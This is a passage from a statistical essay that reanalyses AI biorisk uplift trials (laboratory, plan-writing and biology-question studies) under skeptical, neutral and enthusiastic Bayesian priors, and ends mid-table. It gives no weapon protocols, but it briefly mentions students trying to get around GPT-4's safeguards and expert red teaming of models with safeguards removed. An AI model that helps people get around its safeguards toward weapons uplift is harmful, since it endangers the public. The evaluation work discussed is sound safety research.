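The AI group had one fewer finisher even though it did better on two of the three core tasks. Fourteen people with AI produced virus, but only four of them had also succeeded at DNA assembly, compared with five of the nine who produced virus without AI.

Active Site describes the chance of completing the sequence as the product of the chances for each task, which is exact only if the tasks are independent. If success at DNA assembly and virus production were unrelated, about two people in each group would have managed both. Five people in one group and four in the other did, which suggests that a few capable people accounted for much of the success. Help that gets the typical participant through one step may do little to increase the number who can manage every step.

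Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into stages and found the AI group ahead at 21 of the 22 stages they monitored. Their statistical model of progress put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is some evidence of uplift, but it is weaker than 21 out of 22 suggests. Anyone who reaches the fifth stage of a task has also passed the first four, so a small early lead can reappear at every later stage.

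Some stages also measured activity rather than correct work. One stage counted participants as having requested the right materials for DNA assembly even if they had also requested wrong ones, which Rodriguez and colleagues found some had done. The same lenient coding applied to the internet-only group, so it distorts the comparison only if requesting extra items was more common in one group.

### The pooled estimate

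Because few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model after seeing the results. The model estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps. For the core sequence, the estimated risk ratio is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

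The raw ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, but the model's estimate is above 1 because the model also uses results from tasks on which the AI group did better. Active Site's public summary gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 times for the average novice's uplift, which matches the model's interval. The raw counts alone give a wider range, 0.24 to 2.62, so the narrower range depends on the model's assumptions as well as the data.

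The statistical model assumes that AI has similar effects on the five tasks, as if they were drawn from a common distribution. It therefore pulls each task's noisy estimate towards the average and treats an unusual result, such as the one for DNA assembly, as partly bad luck. This is reasonable if AI helps in much the same way on every task, for example by explaining procedures, but less reasonable if it helps people grow cells and misleads them about DNA sequences, as the participants' conversations with the AI models suggest.

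The data provide little evidence about which view is right. Hong and colleagues compared four models by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Allowing for differences in individual skill improved the score greatly, from about −363 to −309. Among the models that allowed for these differences, the one that pooled information across tasks scored −309.0 and the one that kept tasks separate scored −310.8. That difference is too small to show that pooling is justified.

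Participants also had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so any help with the first task gave more people a chance at the second. Of those who succeeded at cell culture, 26% with AI and 21% without it went on to produce virus. The risk ratio for virus production is 1.54 among all participants but 1.23 among those who succeeded at cell culture. Roughly half of the apparent benefit for virus production, on the log scale, may therefore be the cell culture benefit counted a second time. The comparison within this smaller group is not randomised, because AI may have affected who reached that stage, but it is a reason not to count the two tasks as separate evidence.

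An average over tasks also gives most weight to the tasks that provide the most information, which are not the ones that stop novices. Weighting the five log odds ratios by their precisions gives an odds ratio of 1.40, with pipetting and cell culture accounting for 54% of the weight. Hong and colleagues' model spreads the weight more evenly, but easy tasks still influence its estimate more than hard ones do.

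The paper describes the priors in all these models as weakly informative, meaning they gently discourage extreme values, but it does not state their centres or widths. Its sensitivity analysis compares the four model structures and does not report the effect of changing the priors. The pooled estimates were broadly similar across the four, so the result is fairly robust to model structure, but readers cannot tell from this comparison how a skeptic or an enthusiast should respond to the result.

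A rough answer is possible if the published interval stands in for the likelihood. On the log scale,

centre = (ln 0.74 + ln 2.62) ÷ 2 = 0.331

standard error = (ln 2.62 − ln 0.74) ÷ 3.92 = 0.323

The centre corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.39, slightly below the published 1.42, which is the mean of a skewed distribution. The standard priors on the risk ratio scale have a precision of 4.62, compared with 9.61 for this estimate.

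| Prior | Risk ratio (95% credible interval) | Any uplift | Risk ratio above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 1.25 (0.74 to 2.10) | 80% | 4% |
| Neutral | 1.39 (0.74 to 2.62) | 85% | 13% |
| Enthusiastic | 1.60 (0.95 to 2.69) | 96% | 20% |

This calculation counts some prior information twice, because the published interval already reflects Hong and colleagues' own priors. If those priors were as weak as described, the error is small. Applying priors designed for the full sequence to a typical single task is harder to justify.

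The upper limit depends less on the prior than the probability of uplift does. It ranges only from 2.1 to 2.7, while the chance that AI gave no help is 20% for the skeptic and 4% for the enthusiast. Hong and colleagues emphasise that their interval excludes effects above about 2.6 times, and that conclusion changes little with the prior. Even the enthusiast gives an effect above 2.62 only a 3% chance, and all three readers put the chance of a tripling below 1%.

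That reassurance depends on pooling the five tasks. An enthusiast who does not believe that they measure a common effect has to rely on the main result, where the upper limit was an odds ratio of 4.0. For that reader, the case against large uplift rests more on the model's assumptions than on the results of the nine successful participants.

### Whose uplift the trial measured

These posteriors all describe the average effect on paid volunteers of models available in mid-2025. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Righetti cites this, and the time other developers need to build useful tools around a new model, as reasons a trial might understate what the models can do in practice.

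The trial's data give limited support to that idea. Among participants with AI, neither heavier use nor more uploaded images predicted success at cell culture. But the estimates were imprecise, and people who struggle may use a chatbot more, which would hide a benefit. Participants with AI also became less confident in its usefulness between the second and eighth weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

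Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. An attacker might be more persistent than a student, or better at getting useful answers, and newer models may help more. The posteriors above do not account for these possibilities.

### Two smaller laboratory pilots

In the Los Alamos pilot, the five people with AI used OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. Romero-Severson and colleagues count success in three ways: completing all the steps on the first attempt, completing them within two attempts, and having laboratory confirmation that the bacteria had made the intended protein. In each group, this confirmation failed for one person who had completed the steps. The percentages are again for the skeptical, neutral and enthusiastic priors, in that order.

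| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Any uplift | Odds ratio above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 70%, 89%, 98% | 26%, 78%, 80% |
| Within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 61%, 75%, 96% | 19%, 58%, 73% |
| Protein confirmed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 61%, 74%, 96% | 18%, 54%, 71% |

Although the first-attempt odds ratio is large, at 6, it raises the probability the skeptic assigns to a doubling only from 14% to 26%, and the enthusiast's from 72% to 80%. On the other two outcomes, both readers' probabilities change by about five percentage points at most. Exact calculations change the first-attempt probabilities by about two points at most.

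The neutral prior performs worst in this trial. Based on ten people's first attempts, it gives a 78% chance that AI at least doubled the odds of success, because under a flat prior enormous effects are no less plausible than moderate ones. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.35 to about 100. A flat prior is a poor choice for a reader who wants to be impartial about a study this small.

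One participant changes either group's success rate by 20 percentage points, so small details matter. According to the paper's text, one more person in the internet-only group succeeded on the second attempt, but its results table lists two more, and only two matches the stated total of three. The experts' guidance probably also narrowed the gap between the groups by the second attempt.

For a study of ten people, the calculation supports Romero-Severson and colleagues' preference for detailed observation over formal tests. The researchers learned more by watching and saw, for instance, an earlier version of the chatbot tell volunteers to press red buttons that the equipment did not have. The argument for observation is weaker for larger trials. Hong and colleagues' trial changed how probable a large effect should seem, even to someone who had expected one.

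Anthropic ran a smaller pilot in 2024, which it described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with a version of the company's Claude model and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. The report gives no counts for the two groups.

Suppose that there were four people in each group and that all eight succeeded. With no failures, the usual variance formula would require division by zero. A common remedy is to add half a person to every cell of the table, which gives a log odds ratio of 0 and a standard error of

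√(2/4.5 + 2/0.5) = 2.11

Either normal prior would then have 91% of the weight in the posterior mean. The skeptic's probability of a doubling would fall from 14% to 13%, and the enthusiast's from 72% to 68%. A null result of this kind gives no one a reason to change their mind about uplift, and Anthropic says the pilot gave no strong evidence either way.

Anthropic learned more from the pilot about how capable novices are without AI. It inferred that tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words, may be a smaller obstacle than many people had suggested. Even for that inference the evidence was weak, because four successes among four people are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 47%. The larger trial later gave the inference mixed support. Without AI, 55% of novices managed to keep human cells growing, but only 18% assembled the DNA correctly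 and 12% produced virus.

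## Studies of written plans and computer tasks under each prior

Studies of written plans and computer tasks collect more data per participant than laboratory studies do. Graders can score a plan instead of just passing or failing it, and one person can answer dozens of questions. Some of these studies report much larger uplift than the laboratory trials did, and at least one result is strong enough to convince someone who starts with the skeptical prior.

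### Two early studies with the same verdict

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports one of the earliest randomised comparisons, which RAND ran in 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers each wrote a plan for a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had a chatbot. Experts rated each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale. Plans written with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average (p = 0.64), and the twelve published scores give a standard error of 0.46.

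Priors for odds ratios do not fit a score, but the same recipe works in points. Mouton and colleagues write that they could have detected a difference of about 1 point, which can serve as the design effect. (A true difference of that size would have reached significance only about half the time.) Both priors then have a standard deviation of 1/1.645, or 0.61 points, and a precision of 2.71. The precision of the data is 4.79, so

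enthusiastic posterior mean = (2.71 × 1 − 4.79 × 0.22) ÷ (2.71 + 4.79) = 0.22 points

A larger study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, followed in January 2024. Fifty biology experts and fifty students each completed five written research tasks, and half of each group had access to GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with access scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it. For students, the difference was 0.25 points. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

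OpenAI gives no standard errors in the text, but it notes in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only outcome. The footnote presumably refers to the experts, whose gain was much larger. With 25 people per group, an estimate must be at least 1.68 times its standard error to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the standard error was at most 0.88/1.68, or about 0.52.

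The results in the table are reanalyses of published figures, with the one-point design effect applied to both studies. Each of the last two columns gives the skeptical, neutral and enthusiastic results, in that order.

| Study | Gain in points (standard error) | Any gain | Gain of at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 12 teams | −0.22 (0.46) | 35%, 31%, 73% | 0.1%, 0.4%, 2% |
| OpenAI, 50 experts | 0.88 (0.52) | 90%, 95%, 99% | 11%, 41%, 43% |

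The enthusiast began with a 50% chance that AI would produce a large gain, of at least a point. Both RAND and OpenAI reported no statistically significant uplift, but RAND's result should have reduced that chance to about 2%, or slightly more if we allow for the imprecision of a standard error estimated from twelve teams. OpenAI's result for experts should have reduced it only to 43%.

Differences in access may explain some of the contrast. One of RAND's two chatbots refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. OpenAI gave its experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent time trying to get around its safeguards. RAND's null result therefore applies to chatbots with refusals in place, and the same models may have helped more without them.

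Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. A p-value of 0.64 cannot support that conclusion, but they also found that no team, with or without AI, wrote a plan the experts considered satisfactory, which is better evidence. The averages were 3.3 and 3.5 out of 9, so even a full-point gain would have left a typical plan with several flaws.

Walsh (2024) criticized the correction for multiple comparisons, pointing out that without it OpenAI's result would have counted as evidence that the chatbot could help. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups, or 50 comparisons in all. If the correction covered all of them, each test had to reach p = 0.001 instead of 0.05. With 25 people per group, this raises the effect needed for 80% power from about 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations. OpenAI itself observed that such corrections are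 meant to prevent false positives, but that a false negative may do much more harm in a test for dangerous capabilities.

### Anthropic's plan-writing trials

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic, apparently leaving out OpenAI's older study. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric.

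In a comparison of studies by Gupta and colleagues, scores were 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with the internet alone, and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic reports that plans written with Claude 4 models contained substantially fewer critical failures.

A ratio based on so few people needs a measure of spread before anyone can combine it with a prior. But we can work backwards and ask how much the scores would have to vary before a skeptic could reasonably doubt the result. With nine people per group and the same relative spread in each,

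standard error of the log ratio = (standard deviation ÷ mean) × √(2/9)

Under the skeptical prior for risk ratios, the chance of no uplift given the Opus 4 result is below 2.5% as long as the standard deviation within each group is no more than about 79% of the mean. For Sonnet 4, the limit is about 51%. The standard deviation of scores on a detailed rubric might well be half their mean, so a skeptic would probably accept the Opus 4 result but might not accept the Sonnet 4 result.

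The size of the effect is less certain. If the standard deviation were half the mean, the skeptic would see a 59% chance that Opus 4 at least doubled scores, and the enthusiast an 83% chance. The prior also describes a change in the chance of success, and doubling a plan's score doesn't necessarily double that chance, because a plan can earn many points on a rubric and still contain an error that would make it fail.

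Besides this trial, Anthropic relied on expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous help, and several tests of virology knowledge, according to the system card for the two models. The threshold in question was AI Safety Level 3, which brings stricter protections. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that this level concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. Anthropic applied the protections to Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that level of help.

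An enthusiastic prior is the natural test of a "cannot rule out" standard. A developer that follows the standard adds safeguards unless the evidence would reassure somebody who expected large uplift, so an imprecise study leads to more caution. The same study would lead to no action if the developer waited for a statistically significant difference. Anthropic's wording doesn't put a number on "significantly", so two people can agree on the posterior and still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

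For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, *Section 2* reports that nobody in the virology trial produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial of catastrophic scenarios, graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. This is more reassuring the more plans they graded. If there were ten, finding none would still be compatible with a true rate as high as 26% (since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05), while with a hundred the limit would be 3%.

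The virology trial's average counts of critical failures can be used to compare Claude models with each other, but not with internet access alone. To reanalyse such a trial, an outside statistician needs the average for an internet-only group, the number of people in each group and the spread of their scores. A developer could report these figures in one line without revealing anything dangerous.

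### Novices answering biology questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) published an interval in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and coding tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Participants with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. The others could use the internet but no language model.

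The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times. The distinction determines which prior applies. Someone who took 4.16 for a ratio of success rates and used the risk ratio prior would get a skeptical estimate of 3.1, which is too low. On the odds ratio scale,

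standard error = (ln 6.87 − ln 2.63) ÷ 3.92 = 0.245

The precision of the data is therefore 16.66, compared with 2.345 for the standard priors, and the posterior means are

skeptical: (16.66 × 1.426) ÷ 19.00 = 1.250

enthusiastic: (16.66 × 1.426 + 2.345 × 1.074) ÷ 19.00 = 1.382

| Prior | Posterior odds ratio (95% credible interval) | Odds ratio above 2 | Odds ratio above 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
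| Skeptical | 3.5 (2.2 to 5.5) | 99% | 78% |
| Neutral | 4.2 (2.6 to 6.9) | over 99% | 92% |
| Enthusiastic | 4.0 (2.5 to 6.2) | over 99% | 91% |

The prior has only 12% of the weight in the posterior mean, so the three readers reach similar estimates. The enthusiast's estimate is slightly below the neutral one because the observed uplift was larger than even the enthusiast had expected.

The result conflicts with the skeptical prior, under which an estimate this high had about a 2% chance. With the heavy-tailed skeptical prior described earlier, the odds ratio is 3.8 instead of 3.5.

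A reader with a normal prior centred on zero would still see at least a 2.5% chance of no uplift after seeing the data only if the prior's standard deviation were 0.088 or less. Such a reader would have been at least 95% sure in advance that AI changes the odds of a correct answer by less than a fifth. Few people could defend that prior for questions of this kind, so any reasonable prior leads to the same conclusion about the direction of the effect.

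The study's design has weaknesses that no choice of prior can correct. Ten people, most with backgrounds in the humanities or social sciences, answered all 206 questions outside the long coding tasks. They alternated between working with and without AI, which removes differences in general ability, but ten people are a small sample for estimating how well novices use chatbots. If the true log odds ratio varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the published interval left that variation out, including it would raise the standard error to about 0.29 and change the skeptic's estimate to 3.3 (1.9 to 5.5).

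Even with AI, novices got about five answers in six wrong, although the scoring was strict, since many questions required participants to pick every correct statement from a list. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22.2%.

This result could meet a threshold based on ratios but miss one set in percentage points. From a base rate of 5%, the 30-point gain in McCaslin and colleagues' example text requires an odds ratio of about 10. All three readers are almost certain that AI at least doubled the odds, but they would put the chance of an odds ratio that high below one in a thousand.

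The AI models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. About four in five participants with AI asked it for a direct answer at least once. Much of what Zhang and colleagues measured may therefore be the models' ability to answer questions, reduced by any points novices lost when they doubted correct answers or had to choose between conflicting ones.

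### What Amazon's rule records as no uplift

Amazon's 2026 study had 527 usable entries, which makes it much larger than the trials of written plans described above. Gupta and colleagues had one group write plans with the internet on the first day and revise them with AI on the second. A second group had only the internet, a third had AI from the start, and both stopped after one day. This design let them estimate both "generative" uplift, the advantage of plans written with AI over plans written without it, and "revisionist" uplift, the improvement in the first group's plans after the second day.

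A gain on a measure counted as material only if, in both comparisons, it was statistically significant after correction and reached 10% of the scale. Only plans for radiological weapons, which spread radiation without a nuclear explosion, met this rule. AI improved revisions of chemical plans on some operational measures, but not by enough to count as material. Plans for biological and nuclear weapons showed no material uplift.

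The paper shows the size of each difference only in a coloured chart, without standard errors, so readers cannot calculate posteriors from it. The group sizes do allow an illustration. For biological weapons, 49 people wrote plans with AI and 90 wrote them without. Suppose that scores on an 11-point measure have a standard deviation of 2 points, so that

standard error = 2 × √(1/49 + 1/90) = 0.36 points

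The 1-point threshold can also serve as the design effect. If the correction covers 20 measures, a difference must reach about 1.07 points to be significant. The table shows two invented results for the generative comparison.

| Observed gain | Verdict under the rule | Chance of any gain: skeptic, enthusiast | Chance of at least 1 point: skeptic, enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | No material uplift | 99%, over 99% | 20%, 50% |
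| 0.1 point | No material uplift | 60%, 86% | 0.1%, 1% |

The rule gives the same verdict for a gain of 0.1 point as for a gain of 1.0 point. At 0.1 point, even the enthusiast should accept that material uplift is very unlikely. At 1.0 point, the enthusiast still gives material uplift an even chance, and the skeptic is nearly certain that AI helped. A safety team could distinguish the two results by claiming that uplift is immaterial only when the enthusiast's probability of material uplift is below a stated level, such as 5%.

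Requiring both comparisons to pass makes the rule even stricter. Gupta and colleagues found significant changes in opposite directions in at least one domain, so a model can help people write a plan from scratch without helping them revise one. An attacker who starts with nothing cares mainly about the first kind of help.

The revision comparison is also biased towards finding uplift. No group revised its plans without AI, so the measured improvement includes whatever people would have gained from a second day's work. Neither a larger sample nor a different prior would remove that bias.

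A strict rule is defensible. Gupta and colleagues chose their criteria before collecting data, and they graded many measures, any one of which could have triggered a finding by chance. Expert graders rated between 19% and 69% of the AI-assisted plans as containing expert-level instruction, depending on the domain. A looser rule that counted such plans would have flagged every domain without showing that AI added anything to what the internet offers.

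Another of the study's thresholds is the share of past plots that got as far as delivering the weapon. Graders estimated each plan's chance of doing so, and Gupta and colleagues compared the average estimate with that share.

| Domain | Past plots that used an agent | Threshold | Average estimate for AI-assisted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 214 of 387 | 55% | 11% |
| Biological | 23 of 89 | 26% | 7% |
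| Radiological | 3 of 42 | 7% | 23% |

Radiological plans had the highest estimates but also by far the lowest threshold. Their 23% estimate would have fallen below the biological threshold. Setting thresholds this way makes a model look more dangerous in domains where past attackers usually failed. It also compares experts' guesses about written plans with the record of real plots, and nobody knows how well those guesses are calibrated.

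After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest. This is another null result to check against the enthusiastic prior. The original finding gives reason to expect uplift, so the prior could come from the first test's estimate instead of a planning assumption. A retest with wide uncertainty could fall below the thresholds even if the safeguards had little effect.

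### Why the laboratory results differ

The odds ratio was 4.16 among people answering questions at a computer and 0.78 for the full sequence of tasks in the laboratory trial of novices. Both studies used AI models from around the middle of 2025, so progress in AI is unlikely to explain the difference. Chance is not a very good explanation either, since the log odds ratios differ by 1.68 with a standard error of 0.73 (p = 0.02).

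Priors do not explain the gap between the two studies. Under the skeptical prior, the odds ratio is 0.89 for the laboratory trial and 3.5 for the other study. Under the enthusiastic prior, the odds ratios are 1.57 and 4.0. Applying the same prior to both studies brings their estimates closer together, mostly because the laboratory trial is imprecise and the prior shifts its result more. A reader would have to discount much of the data to conclude that both studies found the same effect.

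The tasks measure different things. Romero-Severson and colleagues point to a large gap between describing a biological design with AI and carrying it out in a laboratory, especially for people without expertise. Anthropic calls text-based trials imperfect proxies because they leave out practical skill, access to materials and persistence.

Extra practical steps would not by themselves remove the uplift, however. Suppose success requires both finding the right instructions and having the skill to follow them, and AI helps only with finding them. If one in ten people who find the instructions can follow them, and AI triples the share who find them, it also triples the share who succeed.

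The relative gain shrinks when most people can find the instructions anyway. Suppose that 60% of novices would find them online, and that an odds ratio of 4.16 raises that share to 86%. If one in ten of those who find them can do the work, success rises from 6% to 8.6%, an odds ratio of only 1.5. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 1,500 people per group. On these invented figures, one should expect the same AI model to show a large effect on questions and an inconclusive laboratory result.

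Some evidence supports this explanation. OpenAI found that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips were easier to find online than it had expected. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI gave no advantage on only one set of problems, a long virology exercise for which everybody received the key scientific paper. Novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper turned a search for information into a reading exercise. The exercise had other problems, including an omission from the instructions, so this result is only suggestive. The explanation is also incomplete, because some participants in the laboratory trial failed after the AI gave them wrong advice about materials.

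The difference between the tasks matters for anyone who wants to use computer studies as a prior for laboratory trials. Taken at face value, Zhang and colleagues' estimate has eight times the precision of the laboratory result. Combining the two gives

(16.66 × 1.426 − 2.093 × 0.251) ÷ (16.66 + 2.093) = 1.24

which is an odds ratio of 3.5. Answers to biology questions would then have outweighed the bench work of 153 people.

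An analyst can prevent this by widening the prior to allow for doubt about whether the effect carries over. With an added standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, the combined odds ratio falls to 1.3 and the chance of any uplift in the laboratory is 68%. The value of 1 is a guess. Researchers would need to test several AI models both ways, with similar participants, to estimate it.

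## When the data are too sparse to settle the question

A study is too sparse to settle a question if the answer changes between priors that everyone accepted beforehand. This depends on the question as well as the amount of data. For example, the laboratory trial of novices was too sparse to settle whether AI helped at all, but it came close to settling whether AI nearly tripled the odds of success.

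Fayers and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented trial of chemotherapy before surgery for cancer of the oesophagus. They treat a gain of 5 percentage points in two-year survival as worthwhile, and suggest stopping recruitment once a skeptic gives that gain a 90% chance. After 100 deaths, the enthusiast gives it a 96% chance but the skeptic only 68%, so recruitment continues. After 200 deaths, with the same ratio between the death rates, the enthusiast gives it 99% and the skeptic 91%, so recruitment can stop. By then, the prior's share of the posterior mean has fallen from 56% to 39%.

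### How many successes it takes

That share, the prior weight, determines how far apart two readers end up. Call it w, so that

w = prior precision ÷ (prior precision + data precision)

If y is the study's estimate and δ is the design effect, both on the log odds ratio scale, then

skeptic's posterior mean = (1 − w) × y

enthusiast's posterior mean = (1 − w) × y + w × δ

Subtracting one reader's posterior mean from the other's cancels y and leaves w × δ. The gap between the two readers therefore depends on the study's precision, not its result. A more striking result would shift both posterior means by the same amount and leave the gap unchanged.

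If the laboratory trial had gone to plan, about 14 people would have succeeded without AI and 31 with it. The precision of the data would have been 7.1, against 2.345 for the prior, and w would have been 0.25. The enthusiast's odds ratio would then have been 30% above the skeptic's. The trial actually had nine successes, so the precision was only 2.1 and w was 0.53. The gap on the log scale was 0.53 × 1.074, or 0.57, which puts the enthusiast's odds ratio 76% above the skeptic's.

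Suppose the two readers consider themselves in agreement if their odds ratios are within 20% of each other. Then w × 1.074 must be at most ln 1.2, or 0.182, so the prior weight w can be at most 0.17 and the data precision must be at least 11.5. When successes are rare and split about evenly between the two groups, the data precision is roughly a quarter of the total number of successes.

| Successes in both groups | Participants, if 5.9% succeed | Prior weight | Enthusiast's odds ratio ÷ skeptic's |
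|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68 | 0.70 | 2.12 |
| 9 | 153 | 0.51 | 1.73 |
| 20 | 340 | 0.32 | 1.41 |
| 46 | 780 | 0.17 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 1,700 | 0.09 | 1.10 |

The trial would have needed about 46 successes, which means some 780 participants at the success rate it observed. Including the failures in the variance raises the number of participants to about 830. The planners expected about 45 successes, but among only 153 people and unevenly split, which makes each success less informative than the rule of thumb assumes. A trial of 780 would cost nearly $10 million at the original cost per participant, but the actual figure would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed, according to METR's post about the trial.

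An easier task would be cheaper than a larger trial, but it might be a worse proxy for what an attacker has to do. An intermediate outcome has the same drawback. For example, 58 people in the AI group and 49 in the group without AI reached the first milestone in growing cells. That is plenty of data, but few people doubt that a novice can keep cells alive for one round.

The skeptic and the enthusiast can agree on the estimate and still disagree on a decision. With 46 successes, their posterior means are 0.68 posterior standard deviations apart. If the materiality threshold fell midway between those means, the skeptic would put the chance that the effect exceeds it at 37% and the enthusiast at 63%. A study needs far less data to bring them to the same decision when the true effect is well away from the threshold.

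### Working backwards from a result

Reverse-Bayes analysis starts from a conclusion and works out which prior would lead to it, as in the earlier calculation of how much skepticism would overturn the bowel cancer result. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who applied it to extrasensory perception in 1950. If somebody correctly guesses 20 random digits in a row, the likelihood ratio in favour of extrasensory perception is 10²⁰, so only a reader whose prior odds were below one in 10²⁰ could still think it less likely than not. After three correct guesses, prior odds below one in a thousand would be enough. Believers and doubters would never agree on a prior, but they can agree on this threshold, and so on which prior odds each side has to defend.

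Matthews (2018), in *Beyond ‘significance’*, turned this into a method for ordinary confidence intervals, which he calls the Analysis of Credibility. For a statistically significant result, it finds the skeptical prior that is just strong enough to make the 95% credible interval touch no effect. Let L and U be the logarithms of the two ends of the confidence interval for a ratio. The estimate is then y = (L + U)/2 and its standard error is s = (U − L)/3.92. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation τ, the credible interval touches zero when the posterior mean is 1.96 posterior standard deviations above it:

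(y ÷ s²) ÷ √(1/s² + 1/τ²) = 1.96

Squaring both sides, and using the fact that y² − 1.96²s² equals L × U, gives

τ² = 1.96² × s⁴ ÷ (L × U)

The prior's own 95% range ends at 1.96τ, which simplifies to

skepticism limit (log scale) = (U − L)² ÷ (4 × √(L × U))

A reader who was already 95% sure that the effect lay inside this limit can accept the data and still not be convinced. As the interval gets closer to no effect, L shrinks and the limit grows. Matthews gives two invented trials with p-values close to 0.03. In the trial of 100 people, the limit is an odds ratio of 7.3, so nearly any skeptic could remain unconvinced. In the trial of 1,000 people, it is 1.69.

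The one significant success rate in the laboratory trial was for cell culture among the 128 people who met the attendance rule. Hong and colleagues report a risk ratio between 1.022 and 1.625, so L is 0.0218, U is 0.4855 and

skepticism limit = 0.4637² ÷ (4 × √(0.0218 × 0.4855)) = 0.523

which is a risk ratio of 1.69. (Rounding the interval to 1.02 and 1.63 first would give 1.75, a sign of how much depends on the lower end.) It takes only mild skepticism to fall within this limit. In the internet-only group 62.5% of these participants succeeded, and a rate of 62.5% cannot rise more than 1.6-fold, so anyone who accepts that base rate already believes that the ratio is below 1.69. The standard skeptical prior allows risk ratios up to 2.5, which is too generous for such an easy task, and even so its credible interval only just excludes no effect, with a lower end of 1.01.

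Zhang and colleagues' result for novices answering biology questions is much harder to dismiss. The interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, gives a skepticism limit of 1.18. As the previous section noted, few people could defend a prior that narrow. When successes are rare, it carries as much information as an earlier study with about 270 successes in each group and no difference between them. Held and colleagues find nearly the same limit, 1.19, for RECOVERY, a large trial of steroids for patients hospitalized with COVID-19.

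Convincing a skeptic in this sense is a demanding standard, because a reader exactly at the limit already thinks there is a 97.5% chance of uplift. That probability is more than enough to justify many precautions.

For results that are not significant, Matthews calculates how large an effect an advocate could have expected and still claim credible evidence for it. This calculation requires an estimate in the direction the advocate expects. The laboratory trial's odds ratio of 0.78 is in the opposite direction, so the standard method does not apply, and Matthews would require a custom-made prior with its own justification.

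Such a prior is easy to find. Keep the spread of the standard priors and move the centre until the posterior gives uplift a 95% chance. The posterior standard deviation is 0.475, so the posterior mean must be 1.645 × 0.475, or 0.781, and

prior mean = (4.438 × 0.781 + 2.093 × 0.251) ÷ 2.345 = 1.70

That is an odds ratio of about 5.5, nearly twice the centre of the enthusiastic prior and twice what the forecasting panel's median answers implied. Someone with this prior would have been 99.5% sure of uplift before the trial. The prior also fits the data poorly, giving only about a 4% chance of a result at least this far from its centre in either direction. A few people may have expected that much help from mid-2025 models, but they would need evidence from outside the trial to remain sure of it.

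### When nobody in one group succeeds

Researchers who choose tasks that novices rarely complete will often see no successes in the internet-only group. With a true success rate of 5% and 20 people, this happens 36% of the time. If three of 20 people succeed with AI and none of 20 without it, the estimated odds ratio is infinite. The likelihood keeps rising as the odds ratio grows, so a flat prior gives no usable posterior.

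The usual correction, adding half a person to every cell, gives an odds ratio of 8.2. Adding a tenth of a person gives 36, and the data give no reason to prefer either figure. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in a sparse‐event meta‐analysis* notes that such corrections can change a study's estimated effect and inflate its variance.

An informative prior removes the need for a correction. With a likelihood based on Fisher's exact test, the probability that AI at least doubled the odds is 37% under the skeptical prior and 87% under the enthusiastic prior. *Second-Generation Aldosterone Synthase Inhibitors for Hypertension*, a meta-analysis of blood pressure drugs, uses a very wide normal prior for rare side effects, with a standard deviation of 2.82 on the log odds ratio scale. With this prior, the probability would be 91%. Like the flat prior in the Los Alamos pilot, that prior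 makes enormous effects quite plausible.

Readers usually also know something about the base rate, which matters a great deal here. The next table shows, by numerical integration, how the three successes in 20 update the prior for uplift if a reader is certain of the success rate without AI.

| Success rate without AI | Chance of no successes among 20 | Skeptic: odds at least doubled | Enthusiast: odds at least doubled |
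|---|---|---|---|
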